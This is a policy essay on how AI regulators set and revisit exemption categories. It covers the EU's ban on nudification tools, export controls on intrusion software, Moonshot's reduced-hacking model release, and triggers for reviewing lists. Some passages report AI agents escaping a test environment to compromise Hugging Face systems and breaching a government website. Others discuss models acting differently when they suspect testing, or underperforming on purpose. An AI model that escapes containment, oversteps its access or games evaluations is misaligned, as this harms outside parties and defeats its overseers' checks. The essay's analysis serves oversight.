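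A drafter who exempted entertainment in 2021 was probably thinking of computer-controlled opponents, which cannot befriend players. Language models changed what fictional characters could do, and children could talk to these characters on ordinary phones. The AI Act's eight high-risk areas do not include companionship. The Act bans seriously harmful manipulation. It also requires chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but Character.AI's users generally knew this, and some became attached anyway.

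A California law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026 has a better exemption. The law requires operators to have a procedure for responding when a user mentions suicide, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. It exempts a video game character only if the character keeps to the subject of the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual conduct. A shopkeeper in a fantasy game who can only talk about the swords he sells is exempt, but he would lose the exemption if he could also ask players how they have been feeling.

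## Image generators and security software

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy's fast-track list included image generators alongside weather forecasting. Mowshowitz objected that thirty words of text are enough to make an image generator do frightening things. In a famous example from that January, X users shared AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, and one post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members used ordinary tools, including Microsoft's free image generator.

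The bill's drafters were worried about major security risks such as bioweapons, and an image generator probably does little to help with those. The entry may therefore have been sound for those risks, but it did not account for sexual abuse, which had been a known use of this technology for more than six years.

### Nine years or eleven months

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | The news site Motherboard reports that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" is putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos |
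| June 2019 | Motherboard reports on DeepNude, an app that undresses women in photographs, and its maker withdraws it a day later |
| September 2023 | Spanish police investigate AI nudes of more than twenty schoolgirls in the town of Almendralejo |
| May and June 2024 | The EU adopts a directive on violence against women, then the AI Act |
| January 2026 | An international outcry follows when X users get the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs |
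| 6 May 2026 | EU negotiators agree on a ban |
| 27 July 2026 | The amended AI Act enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

The EU ban came nine years after the first reports, nearly seven and a half years after the first well-known app, and eleven months after the Grok scandal. The relevant figure depends on what one thinks went wrong in 2024.

The legislators who signed the AI Act knew about sexual deepfakes. A directive they had adopted a month earlier gave member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publicly share such images. The Act itself required people who publish deepfakes to label them, though a label does little for a girl whose classmates are looking at the picture. The legislators had therefore chosen to punish the people who spread the images rather than restrict the tools. Judged by what experts were saying at the time, that choice,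 if it was an error, was one from the start and not the result of later changes in capability.

The main change afterwards was easier access. DeepNude's users had to find and install an obscure program, while Grok was already part of a huge social network. Users there generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). In a February 2026 joint statement, 61 privacy authorities expressed particular concern about image generation "integrated into widely accessible social media platforms", as quoted in Biometric Update's *europe formalizes concerns about genai enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*.

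Eleven months is fast for the EU, and it was possible partly because a suitable bill was already in progress. The Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, mostly to simplify it, but had not included a ban on these tools. Parliament and the member states each added one the following spring. Their negotiators agreed on the wording on 6 May, and national ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). If the scandal had broken a year later, the legislators would have needed a new proposal, and the original Act took more than three years.

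The harm is widespread but hard to count. For *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. *Targeted and Ignored* reports that deepfake pornography depicts, or is associated with, 50 members, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The term "associated" is used broadly. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, which is closer to one woman in 35. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifying tool next to a politician's portrait or biography. Some of the remaining results were old search records for images that may never have existed. The gateway pages are perhaps the most telling find, because they don't need to host any image for a visitor to be able to make one in a minute or so.

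### How the ban works

The new rule is defined by output. For adults, it covers realistic material, such as an image, video or sound recording, that depicts an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in a sexually explicit act, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel rule covers child sexual abuse material regardless of consent, with exceptions for work such as police investigations and safety testing.

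Almost any good image model could produce such output without safeguards, so a ban on the ability alone would have outlawed image generators. Article 5(1a) of the European Union's amending regulation instead bars providers from putting a system on the market in two cases.

1. Making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Making it is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, capabilities or features, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

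In short:

banned = purpose or (foreseeable and not safeguarded).

The first case depends on a system's intended purpose, so it has the usual weakness that providers write their own descriptions. The second case addresses this weakness by requiring a provider that describes its undressing app as a fashion tool to show that the app won't undress people. It also doesn't apply to a capable system with adequate safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering both requests and results. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely.

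That standard should go out of date more slowly than a number would. If much better filters appear in 2028, a provider still using those of 2026 may be in breach even if the law hasn't changed. But a company can't look up whether its filter is good enough. The Commission's draft guidelines may help, though they are open for comment until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect.

A photo editor that only adjusts brightness or swaps backgrounds is legal, because Article 5(1b) excludes edits that don't expose more of anyone's intimate parts or alter a sexual act. Suppose an update lets users mark part of a photo and describe what should replace it. The editor's purpose is still innocent, but some users will obviously mark clothes, so the developer now needs safeguards. With good ones, the editor remains legal even if a determined user occasionally gets past them. Under Colorado's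 method of naming harmless products, "photo editor" would have stayed on the list after the update.

A dedicated nudifying app is the easy case because its purpose alone disqualifies it, so nobody needs to examine its filters. The preamble does allow for a system that makes intimate images of consenting adults, if the provider can reliably collect and demonstrate consent. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, published by the Swedish digital-rights group Femte juli, objects that such tools can hardly know whether someone has consented. The objection is fair for an app whose only check is a tick box. It matters less for general image generators, which can refuse all realistic nudes of real people and lose few legitimate users.

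The ban is much harder to apply to open-weight image models, because it covers AI systems and a file of weights is arguably only a component of one. Alexandersson thinks it isn't obvious that the ban covers distributing a general model's weights, but that someone who makes and shares an add-on for undressing people in images would be providing a prohibited system. The Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't protect that person, because it doesn't cover prohibited practices.

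Many of these cases will probably depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". A developer can clean the training data or train a model to refuse before publishing it, but a filter that runs alongside the model works only until a user deletes it. If deleting the filter takes one line of code, it is hard to call that a significant modification, whereas retraining the model on thousands of new pictures surely is one. Ready-made add-ons fall somewhere in between, because making one takes substantial work but downloading one takes almost none.

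The human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch had asked for roughly this allocation of blame. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban but argued that nobody can guarantee that safeguards will hold, so liability should fall on providers who neglect them and on third parties who remove them. The final text mostly follows this approach. It also lets a provider's duty to correct misuse vary with how it released the system. This is realistic because the publisher of a downloaded model cannot fix other people's copies. A publisher that has given up control therefore has a weaker duty after release than a company that kept it.

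The rule for users is narrower. A deployer, meaning someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making such material, not by producing it by accident. Alexandersson writes that a person who does this on a home computer breaks the Act directly. That seems doubtful, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law would usually have to deal with a teenager who does this at home, as Alexandersson also expects in practice.

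Enforcement has started with the services people use to find the apps. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, officials sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the ban's first day. Providers risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore, and fines do little to deter operators nobody can identify. A week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it.

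### Why security tools are usually exempt

Lawmakers have had better reasons to exempt security software, which Colorado exempted by name. A firewall or antivirus program protects whoever installs it, and delaying it for licensing would leave hospitals and banks exposed.

Some of the most valuable security tools look for flaws, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider do something its owner never allowed. Defenders have to locate a flaw before they can repair it, and they often have to demonstrate that it is dangerous, because busy developers ignore vague warnings. Attackers want the same location and the same demonstration. Once a repair exists, the owners of all the affected machines have to install it, because an attacker can still use the flaw against any machine without it.

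### The intrusion-software entry

Export officials faced this problem long before AI was good at finding flaws. In the early 2010s, companies such as Hacking Team in Italy and the Anglo-German Gamma Group sold governments software for secretly reading people's phones and computers, and researchers found Gamma's product targeting Bahraini activists. In December 2013, the Wassenaar states added "intrusion software" to their control lists. They defined it, roughly, as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and to take data from the device or change how its programs run.

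The states controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, so a traveller with an infected phone wasn't exporting a listed item. The control on technology caused most of the trouble, because "technology" in export law includes technical information. An explanation of how to defeat a phone's protections is useful for developing spyware, but honest researchers also send such explanations to the phone's manufacturer.

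When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it might need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of export licences, because its security staff work in many countries and constantly discuss flaws with each other. That autumn HP pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for finding flaws that the manufacturers then repair. It saw no simple way to handle the discoveries under Japan's version of the rule. Meanwhile, the spyware companies could apply for licences like any other exporter. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad one in 2015 and revoked it the next year.

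The United States shelved its proposal and reopened negotiations with the other Wassenaar states. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt two activities from the controls on technology. The first is vulnerability disclosure, which means finding a flaw and reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The second is cyber incident response, which means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. A document that is exempt when a researcher emails it to a manufacturer can therefore be controlled if the researcher sells it to a spyware company.

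These exclusions fit the hazard well because they depend on who receives the information and why, but they came four years after the entry. The United States applied its own version only in March 2022, more than eight years after the states first agreed to control such software. The researchers' complaint was simple, and nobody seriously argued that reporting a flaw to the product's manufacturer should need a licence, but more than forty governments still had to agree on the wording.

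### A published model that can find and use flaws

The 2017 exclusions rest on the assumption that a person finds a flaw and then chooses whom to tell. By 2026, general-purpose models could do much of the work of finding flaws, and could show that a flaw was usable, for anyone who asked. The intrusion-software entry hardly covers these models, because it applies to systems specially designed for intrusion and they are designed for general use. The Wassenaar lists also exclude software in the public domain, and that exclusion probably covers any model that anyone can download.

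The Chinese company Moonshot AI released such a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises advances in coding, 3D modelling and financial research, all of which would look harmless on a list of intended purposes. But Moonshot was worried enough about hacking to remove material on cyberattacks from the training data, so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

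Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the attack material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The full version had scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. So most of the improvement did not depend on the material Moonshot removed, probably because exploiting a flaw takes much the same understanding of programs as writing and repairing them. K3.1 Pro is very good at coding. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. To remove much more of the hacking ability, Moonshot might have had to make the model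 worse at the coding work it was selling.

Still, the removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also achieved Moonshot's stated aim on this test, moving the model's score from above that of DeepSeek's model (90.5%) to below it (81%). This aim is modest, because the acceptable level rises whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model. If every developer stayed just below the best open model, the level would stop rising, but one careless release would raise it for all of them.

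Moonshot had promised the full weights by 4 November and has since published them. The company, not a regulator, chose the test and decided that 81% was low-risk and 90.5% was not.

### Whether the image ban could serve as a model

Each step of the test in Article 5(1a) would produce worse results in a law on hacking, although consent would play a similar part. A security firm may legally break into a client's network if the client agrees.

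A rule based on purpose would ban the tools that security firms use to test their clients' defences, because those tools are designed for breaking in. A rule based on foreseeability would cover every strong coding model. The outcome would then depend on the safeguards, and filtering images is much easier than filtering help with hacking. An image filter can detect nudity in the picture itself, and refusing all nudes of real people would block few legitimate uses. A report of a flaw looks the same whether the reader plans to repair the program or attack it, and a model that refused to discuss flaws would be of little use to the people who repair them. Moonshot's cut presumably made defenders worse off too, because a hospital's security team that downloads K3.1 Pro gets the same weaker version as everyone else.

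A regulator can separate the two uses only by checking who is asking, whose system is involved and what happens to the output. The 2017 exclusions do this for people. A company that runs its model as an online service could do something similar by checking that a customer owns the network before allowing the most sensitive work. Moonshot could have offered the 90.5% version to defenders on those terms, but once it decided to publish the weights, it had to choose one level of ability for everyone.

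## What should force a category to be reconsidered

A trigger is an event, date, measurement or request that obliges a regulator to reconsider a category. The Grok scandal was not a trigger, because no rule required anyone in Brussels to respond to it. A trigger written into law obliges officials to reconsider the category whether or not there is a scandal.

A review trigger makes officials look at a category again, though they may leave it unchanged, while an automatic trigger changes the category's status without a fresh decision. The AI Act contains both kinds. The Commission has to examine the Act's lists every year, and a system that starts profiling people immediately loses its Article 6(3) exemption. An automatic trigger needs much better evidence than a review trigger, because a mistaken review wastes some of officials' time, but a mistaken automatic change can immediately put a harmless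 business under heavy duties.

### Dates

A date is the simplest trigger, and it works even when nobody suspects a problem. Under the AI Act's timetable, given in the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must assess every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need amending. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also consider adding to the eight areas that contain the high-risk uses. Both reviews require the Commission only to assess and report, and it proposes changes "if necessary".

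The first yearly review of the EU's AI Act found a real gap but came out too late to influence the law. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials noted that the Act did not ban systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. They adopted the report on 20 May 2026, two weeks after negotiators had agreed on such a ban. The officials had reviewed 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, the latest of which dated from May 2025. If they had published that autumn, the Commission might have included a ban in the amendments it proposed in November 2025.

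The officials also set aside incidents that posed only hypothetical risks and had harmed nobody. That is a sensible way to shorten a list of 3,791 items, but it would presumably have excluded the Spiez exercise, because nobody made any of the proposed poisons. Reviewers who count only actual harm will tend to confirm an exemption until someone is harmed.

Another weakness is that a new use can join the high-risk list only if it belongs to one of the eight areas the list covers. It must also be at least as risky as the uses already there. One member state asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should count as high-risk, and others who answered a public consultation raised AI companions. The Commission replied that most self-help chatbots fit none of the listed uses, and it promised to monitor them. Companionship is not one of the eight areas, and the Commission does not have to consider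 new areas until 2028, so it could notice this gap every year until then and still leave it open.

Most member states that took part saw no need to change either list. Their main reason was that the bans had only just begun to apply and the high-risk rules had not yet done so, so nobody had experience of them. This is a good reason not to rewrite untested rules, but it doesn't show that the uses outside them are safe, because enforcing the rules would produce little evidence about products they don't cover.

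The remedy for stale evidence is to set a publication deadline and limit the age of the evidence to, say, three months. A legislature can also force reconsideration by letting an exemption expire on a set date unless officials renew it. Officials then have to restate the reasons for the exemption, although a busy office may renew every exemption without reviewing it.

### Expert warnings

Specialists often notice that a technology has changed before it hurts anyone. The European Commission has recruited 60 of them to a scientific panel for the AI Act, on two-year terms. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if it suspects that such a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for the strictest duties.

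After a qualified alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to investigate. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, has firmer wording, in which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But the operative article leaves the choice to the Commission, so no one would have to investigate a model even if sixty experts agreed that it was dangerous.

An alert is also hard to issue. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rule that at least a simple majority of the members, or 31 people, must approve an alert. The drafters wanted a majority because an alert could have serious consequences for a company. That would be a good reason if an alert imposed duties, but it only invites officials to investigate. The members' fields range from cyberattacks to measuring compute, so the few who understand a particular danger must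 persuade many who don't.

The panel has advised the AI Office informally. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control, then contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes this work and mentions no qualified alert. Informal advice is quicker than a vote of 60 people, but it works only while the AI Office wants it.

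Experts outside the EU's system can also give warnings. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. This brief covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The panel concluded that the challenge for governance is moving from models to agents. If that is right, a list that classifies models will miss dangers that come from the tools and permissions around them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, is also a member of the EU's panel. The Commission has to take "other relevant bodies or sources" into account in its yearly review, but nothing obliges it to answer the UN panel before then.

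A better rule would let perhaps ten panel members issue an alert and require the Commission to reply publicly within 60 days, giving reasons if it decides to do nothing. An unfounded alert would then require only one reply from the Commission. The rule should also cover more than general-purpose models, because the panel cannot now formally alert anyone to a specialised virus-design tool or a companion app.

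### Incidents

Legislators often rely on incidents, because it is hard to argue that a product is harmless after it has hurt someone. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the original text. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
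- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report them "without undue delay". A company that sells a minimal-risk system has no such duty. The regulator therefore receives reports about the products it already controls and none about the products it has exempted, where an incident trigger is most needed.

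The Commission's 2025 draft guidance set a high bar for some of these harms. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that a disruption is "serious" if it creates an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, and "irreversible" if, for instance, essential data are permanently lost. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers for two days but staff recovered every record, the hospital would probably have nothing to report under this heading. An infringement of rights counts only if it is significant and on a large scale.

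In July 2026, during an internal evaluation of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) argues that the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack, because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If lawyers can't agree about one of the year's most widely discussed incidents, a company with a less publicized one can easily persuade itself that it has no duty to report.

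Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a further doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a system goes on the market. That exemption is presumably based on the assumption that a model under test can't affect anybody outside the laboratory, but in July 2026 some models did. The exemption therefore seems out of date, at least for models that are good at hacking.

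American states have focused on how quickly developers must report incidents. California requires the largest developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, using much the same definition. According to Fischer and Presta, no escape so far has clearly met that definition, and a shorter deadline makes no difference if an event doesn't have to be reported. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then sent the news to a general public inbox.

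The AI Office has partly made up for the narrow definition by asking providers questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment. This got around the definition, but only after both companies' incidents had made headlines. The answers are also hard to check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter whose signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to develop the means to verify those declarations.

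A better definition would require a company to report any event that shows an assumption behind its exemption to be false, even if nobody was hurt. For pre-release testing, that would mean any case in which a model reached a computer outside the test. For drug discovery, it would mean finding that a customer had altered a model to look for toxicity. Airlines have long reported near misses for the same reason, and Qinghua Lu of the UN panel names aviation among the industries AI can learn from. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also want policymakers to use evidence beyond observed harm, such as simulations and adversarial testing.

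A reporting requirement could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports and burden the small companies that have to write them. Keeping reports to one page would limit this burden. The regulator could open a review only after several similar reports, or after a single report of serious harm that nearly happened.

### Requests from outside

In the United States, a manufacturer of a moderate-risk medical device normally has to notify the FDA before selling it and show that it is equivalent to a device already on the market. Under section 510(m) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, any interested person can petition the FDA to exempt a type of device from this requirement. The FDA publishes the petition and takes comments for 60 days. If it doesn't respond within 180 days of receiving the petition, the petition counts as granted.

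That last rule turns a request for review into an automatic trigger, but only for loosening regulation. A petition to put a device in a stricter class needs new information, and the FDA has to consult an expert committee and the public before granting it. If the FDA does nothing, the device stays in its current class.

Incentives also favor exemption. A manufacturer knows what an exemption is worth to it and can pay lawyers to write the petition, while the patients who might be harmed don't yet know they will be affected. The evidence can be one-sided too. In January 2021 the US health department proposed to exempt 83 types of moderate-risk device, including some software that helps doctors read scans, largely because an FDA database held few or no reports of harm from them. The department and the FDA withdrew the proposal three months later. Few reports may mean that a device is safe, that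 the existing checks kept bad versions off the market, or that hospitals hadn't traced their mistakes to the software.

An exemption list for AI should give people an equal right to ask for stricter treatment. Petitioners could be required to name the entry, the assumption behind it and the fact that has changed, as in the complaint about drones that can now carry a kilogram. This would filter out general unease about AI without requiring petitioners to prove harm. If the regulator hadn't answered after 180 days, a formal review would begin, and the category would keep its status until officials decided.

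### Broken conditions

The US select-agent rules control who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under 42 CFR 73.3, the health secretary can exclude a weakened strain that doesn't pose a severe threat to the public. If someone then restores or enhances the strain's virulence, the rules apply to it again. For example, the Sterne strain of anthrax, which vets use to vaccinate livestock, lacks a piece of DNA that the bacterium needs to cause the usual severe disease. If a laboratory put that DNA back, the strain would be controlled immediately, without any official having to change a list.

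This is a very good design, because the strain is exempt only as long as it stays weak, which is why it was exempted in the first place. But the condition covers only the strain. In 2009 a researcher in Chicago died after catching plague from an excluded strain that nobody had made more virulent. The strain was weak because it was bad at obtaining iron, and an autopsy showed that the researcher had an inherited disorder that overloads the body with iron. The exclusion was probably still sound, since one death in such unusual circumstances doesn't make the strain a threat to the public. But the case shows that an item can become more dangerous because of who is exposed to it, and a condition about the item alone will miss this.

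Under the FDA's rules, a new version of an exempt device loses the exemption if it works by a fundamentally different technology, such as a surgical instrument that cuts with a laser instead of a blade. It also loses the exemption if the manufacturer intends it for a different use, for example by selling to the general public a device that only professionals had used before. The exemption can therefore depend on who has the device as well as what it does.

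The AI Act has a related concept, "substantial modification", which means a change after a system goes on sale that the provider didn't plan for in its initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This definition suits high-risk systems, but an exempt system never had a conformity assessment to compare the change with.

An AI exemption would need its own conditions, and the best candidates are added tools, added autonomy and fine-tuning. A chatbot that explains chemistry is more worrying if it can order from a chemical supplier. A program that changes a company's records without asking is riskier than one that only suggests changes. Fine-tuning, extra training on a smaller set of examples, can give a model a new skill or stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

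These conditions would have to be specific enough to distinguish a harmless new tool, such as a calculator, from a risky one, such as access to a bank account. Companies update AI products every few weeks, and most updates are harmless, so an exemption that ended with every new tool would be useless. A law could, for example, exempt an office assistant only if it cannot send messages, spend money or run code without a person approving each action. The provider could check this before every update, and an inspector could check it afterwards in an afternoon.

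Users complicate this because they can often make the change themselves by connecting a harmless model to other programs. The select-agent rule handles the same problem by applying to the resulting pathogen, whoever made it. An AI rule could likewise put the duty on whoever adds the tool or does the fine-tuning. That would work for businesses, but badly for someone with open weights on a private computer, since nobody else would know about the change. A condition could also cover growth, for instance by ending an exemption once a service has a million users. This would catch some changes in access that occur while the product stays the same.

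### Test results and forecasts

EU countries must test the water at official bathing places. If the results put a beach in the lowest class for five years in a row, the country must permanently ban swimming there or advise against it. This automatic trigger works fairly well because the test measures the hazard itself, and bacteria don't change their behavior when they are being tested.

AI models might behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Recent models sometimes say they suspect this, which is a problem for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Such statements don't prove that the suspicion changes a model's behaviour. But an examiner who sees good behaviour can no longer be confident that ordinary users will see the same, so an exemption that depended on such a test would have a weak basis.

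Faking is less of a problem in tests of ability. A model could do badly on purpose, but it can't solve a difficult hacking problem by pretending, so a high score is much better evidence than a low one. A regulator could reasonably end an exemption based only on a high score on a dangerous task, but shouldn't restore one based only on a low score.

Regulators can use forecasts to act before there is anything to test. Under the AI Act, for example, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, even if it hasn't yet done so. A company's safety policy could go further by setting a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which would apply if the company either observed such a speed-up or expected one.

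This would give a company time to prepare safeguards before it needed them. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and the company may have other reasons for announcing it. In a document for investors, for example, a company has to disclose its risks, but it also benefits if readers believe that its technology is improving fast. A rival could just as easily say that it expects no improvement. Even an honest forecast can be badly wrong, like the one about fast servers that US officials used to justify raising their export limit in 2002.

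Forecasters should say what they expect to happen and by when. If they predict that coding agents will find most flaws in ordinary software by next June, officials can open a review now and close it in July if the prediction hasn't come true.

### How often to review

A simple calculation with invented numbers can compare the cost of reviews with the harm from missing a change. Suppose an exempt category has a chance p = 0.1 of turning dangerous in any year. If it does, it causes harm H = 50 a year until officials notice. Each review costs C = 1 in the same units.

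If officials review the category every T years, the reviews cost C/T a year. A change will come, on average, halfway between two reviews, so the harm goes unnoticed for T/2 years. The total cost is

cost per year = C/T + pHT/2.

This is smallest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

T = √(2C/(pH)) = √0.4 ≈ 0.63 years,

or between seven and eight months. If the category became four times as likely to turn dangerous, the best interval would halve to about 0.32 years. It wouldn't fall to a quarter, because of the square root.

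Any delay D between noticing the danger and acting on it adds pHD a year, which is 5 for a delay of one year.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Unnoticed harm | Harm during delay | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every 0.63 years, act at once | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Review every year, act at once | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Review every 0.63 years, act a year later | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
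| Review every year, act a year later | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 |

Reviewing the list yearly is nearly as good as reviewing it at the best possible interval, so the EU's choice seems reasonable. The delay between collecting evidence and reporting on it matters about fifteen times as much as the interval. The Commission's first review relied on evidence that was almost a year old, and a faster report would have helped far more than more frequent ones.

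Other triggers reduce the need for reviews on fixed dates. If warnings, incidents and petitions immediately revealed three quarters of dangerous changes, scheduled reviews would need to find only the remaining quarter. The best interval between reviews would double to about 1.3 years, and the combined burden of reviews and unnoticed harm would halve to 1.6.

The formula assumes that each category changes independently and that a reviewer always recognises the danger. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. A single new general model can be better than earlier ones at protein design, hacking and image editing, so several exemptions may go out of date the day it is released. A regulator should probably review all the related entries whenever a clearly stronger general model appears, as well as at the yearly review.

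### Which triggers should act alone

With the same numbers and a review every 0.63 years, a change that no other trigger catches does harm equal to about 16 times the burden of an unnecessary review before the next review takes place. A regulator should therefore open a review whenever the chance that the category has become dangerous is more than about one in sixteen. A warning from ten experts, a well-argued petition, a report of a false assumption or a reasoned forecast could each meet that standard, so any one of them should be enough to open a review. Most of these reviews would find nothing wrong, but a regulator that waited for a second signal to avoid them would save only a little staff time and would fail to act on the earliest warnings.

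Imposing a control immediately requires better evidence than starting a review. Suppose controlling the category costs its ordinary users 20 a year and a review takes six months. Controlling it during the review costs 10, whether or not the danger is real, and prevents harm worth 25 if it is. This is worthwhile only if the danger is more than 40% likely to be real.

An expert warning that proves right one time in five falls well short of that. Suppose an independent test is six times as likely to give an alarming result when the danger is real as when it isn't. If the test confirms the warning, the chance that the danger is real rises from 20% to 60%, and a temporary control makes sense. The two signals have to be independent, because two experts who have read the same company announcement count as little more than one.

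A broken condition can be enough on its own to force reconsideration, because the drafters have already decided what should happen. A high score on a dangerous task can also be enough, if officials chose the test in advance. In both cases the company should have a quick way to show that a mistake was made, for example that the test measured the wrong version of its model.

Officials should be slower to exempt something automatically, because a low test score, a lack of incident reports or an unanswered petition can have a cause unrelated to safety. But needless controls also do damage, as Japan's exporters found with the PlayStation 2, so a company that asks for an exemption should get a review with a firm deadline.

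Residual categories can't have most of these automatic triggers. They have no recorded reason for being exempt, so there is no condition that could stop holding and no obvious ability to test for. Only a date, warning, incident or request can prompt a regulator to review such a category, and the regulator should start by writing down the missing reason.

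## How a list is changed, by whom and how fast

Officials who review a category and decide that it is dangerous still need the legal power to reclassify it, and delay at this stage can do more harm than infrequent reviews. The legal routes differ in who has to agree, what evidence they require, whether anyone can appeal and what happens if nobody acts. Inaction seems to have ended the first American export control on AI software.

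### A temporary control for things on no list

American exporters can send most EAR99 goods abroad without a licence. In April 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) created a holding classification for items that need control but don't yet have an entry. Its code is 0Y521, where Y stands for a letter that gives the type of item, such as D for software. The series was empty at first.

1. Officials identify an item that no list covers. They generally find such items when a company asks how to classify a new product, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020). Exporters have no duty to ask whether an unlisted product belongs in the series.
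2. The Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, gets the agreement of the Defense and State Departments. They must find that the item provides a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control. They also decide whether to propose the control to an international body such as the Wassenaar Arrangement.
3. The bureau publishes a final rule describing the item. Exporters then need a licence for every country except Canada, and officials consider each application on its merits.
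4. The classification lasts one year. The bureau can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has submitted its proposal to the international body. Any further extension requires the head of the bureau to find that it serves national security or foreign policy, and to publish that finding.
5. If the bureau neither extends the classification nor moves the item to a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99 again.

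The bureau does not publish a draft first, because exporters could ship the item before the control took effect. One commenter wanted officials to consult the companies that knew the technology. The bureau replied that notifying selected companies would be unfair to the others, but that its technical advisory committees, through which it hears from industry, would review each rule. Officials need the committees' expertise, but a company with a representative on a committee can argue for a definition that leaves out its own product, and its competitors may not know that a rule is being drafted.

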